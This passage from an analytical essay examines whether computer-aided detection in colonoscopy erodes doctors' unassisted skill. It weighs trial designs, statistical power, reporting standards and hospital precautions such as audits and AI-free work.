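The Veterans results suggest that CADe raises detection by about 4.9 percentage points. If turning the software off lowers detection by that much, a doctor who does 20 colonoscopies without it will miss every adenoma in about one extra patient. A doctor in the unexposed group, doing 237 colonoscopies a year for two years, would miss every adenoma in about 23 extra patients.

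Many of these missed growths would be harmless. In the trials with less experienced doctors, Altal and colleagues found no difference in advanced adenomas, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that CADe reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, and that the software leads doctors to remove more harmless growths. A research ethics committee could reasonably approve a trial on these grounds, though the decision would be harder if CADe turned out to prevent cancer.

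An unexposed group would also be easier to justify if there weren't enough devices for everyone. According to the registry entry on MedPath, the Veterans network bought more than 100 devices in late 2022 but could not afford to equip every medical centre, so it allocated them at random. This did not deny any centre a device it would otherwise have been sure to get.

Researchers can recruit an unexposed comparison group only until a tool is adopted everywhere. Jason Dominitz, who led the Veterans trial, told GI & Hepatology News that the network had decided, based on the results, to buy CADe for all its facilities. He also said that CADe's effect on experienced endoscopists' own detection was still an open question. The network can no longer supply an unexposed group to study that question.

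The network could still run a less demanding study. Because chance decided which facilities got CADe first, it could compare early and late users by having all 816 endoscopists work without the software for one month. At about 20 colonoscopies each, the study could detect a difference of about 3 points, before allowing for similarities within facilities. By the same calculation as before, about 800 patients would leave with all their adenomas undetected. The comparison would also miss any loss that happens in the first few months and then stops, because both groups would already have it.

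### Trials under way and what to report

A trial in Larissa, Greece, is designed to test missed learning. According to the copy of its registration on Syfrah (2026), it began in February 2026, and the researchers expect to finish in July 2027. They aim to recruit ten endoscopy trainees and randomly assign them to train with or without computer-aided detection (CADe), then switch each trainee to the other condition. The main outcome is how many adenomas the trainees miss compared with a supervising expert.

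Swapping conditions works best when the first condition leaves no lasting effect, but a study of training is meant to detect lasting effects. The clearest comparison will therefore come before the swap, with about five trainees in each group and no experts who have an established skill to lose.

A large European trial, which Calafiore mentions, randomly assigns groups to colonoscopy with or without CADe and should show its effect on bowel cancer and deaths. Adding a month of AI-free colonoscopies to such a trial would cost far less than starting a new one.

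CONSORT-AI is an existing guideline for reporting trials of AI. *Bridging the experience gap*, a study of junior anaesthetists in Guangdong, followed it in describing the AI model, its inputs and outputs, how people used it and how the researchers handled errors. The anaesthetists made their own decision first, then consulted the AI and could revise their decision. Five scenarios contained deliberately wrong advice.

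A study of lost skill should also report how much participants had used AI before, how much of their work they still did without it, when they last used it before the test, and whether the comparison group had used it too. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the study measured a washout effect, a continuing habit or years of disuse.

### Precaution before proof

Waiting for this kind of proof may seem reckless because a two-year trial takes years to arrange and report. By then, few experts who learned the job without AI may be left, and if they have lost the ability to oversee AI, the harm will already be happening.

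The standards above are for what people can claim to know, but a hospital can act on much weaker evidence. A family doesn't need evidence that a fire is likely before it buys a smoke alarm, though it would want better evidence before moving house. What a hospital should do about AI depends on how expensive or disruptive a precaution is, the harm it might prevent and whether the precaution can wait.

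A clinic has to measure its staff's performance before they start to use AI, because it can't go back and do so later. Many clinics are not ready to do this. Gawron and colleagues report that 40 per cent of Veterans sites in a national assessment did not measure their adenoma detection rate.

Periodic testing is also worth starting now, but a small test of each doctor would be too imprecise. If a doctor finds adenomas in 28 per cent of 20 AI-free colonoscopies, the 95 per cent interval is about 20 points either way. Detecting a 6-point fall in one doctor's rate would take about 810 colonoscopies before and 810 after, or more than three years of each at the Veterans pace. Even a hospital that tested 20 doctors on 20 colonoscopies each per year could reliably detect only falls of more than about 8 points from one year to the next, so hospitals would have to pool their results to detect smaller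 ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls such audits "a research question and not a ready standard", partly because nobody has worked out how often to test or how small a change the audits could detect.

Recorded cases are better for testing individual doctors. Every clip can contain a growth, researchers can plant AI errors, and no patient is at risk. If a doctor finds 70 of 100 growths, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Recordings can't test how well a doctor steers the colonoscope or exposes the lining, so they would supplement the pooled audits.

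Compulsory AI-free work needs stronger evidence because it has greater drawbacks. If CADe adds 4.9 percentage points to detection, doing a fifth of colonoscopies without it lowers the overall rate by about 1 point. Suppose this practice prevents a 6-point fall in unassisted detection, and the software is unavailable for 2 per cent of colonoscopies. The preserved skill then raises the overall rate by 0.02 × 6, or about 0.1 points, through better detection during outages. AI-free work would therefore do more harm than good unless the preserved skill also helped doctors while the software was on, which is close to the fourth claim. The balance could be quite different for jobs where a single failure is catastrophic.

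Teaching staff about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to keep wrong advice from impairing their reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

Hospitals also have to decide which skills to protect. Tanner quotes Eric Poon, Duke Health's chief health information officer, asking "what are the skills that we need to retain?" A hospital could start by listing what staff must do when the AI fails and which of its errors they must catch even when it seems to be working, then test whether staff can do both.
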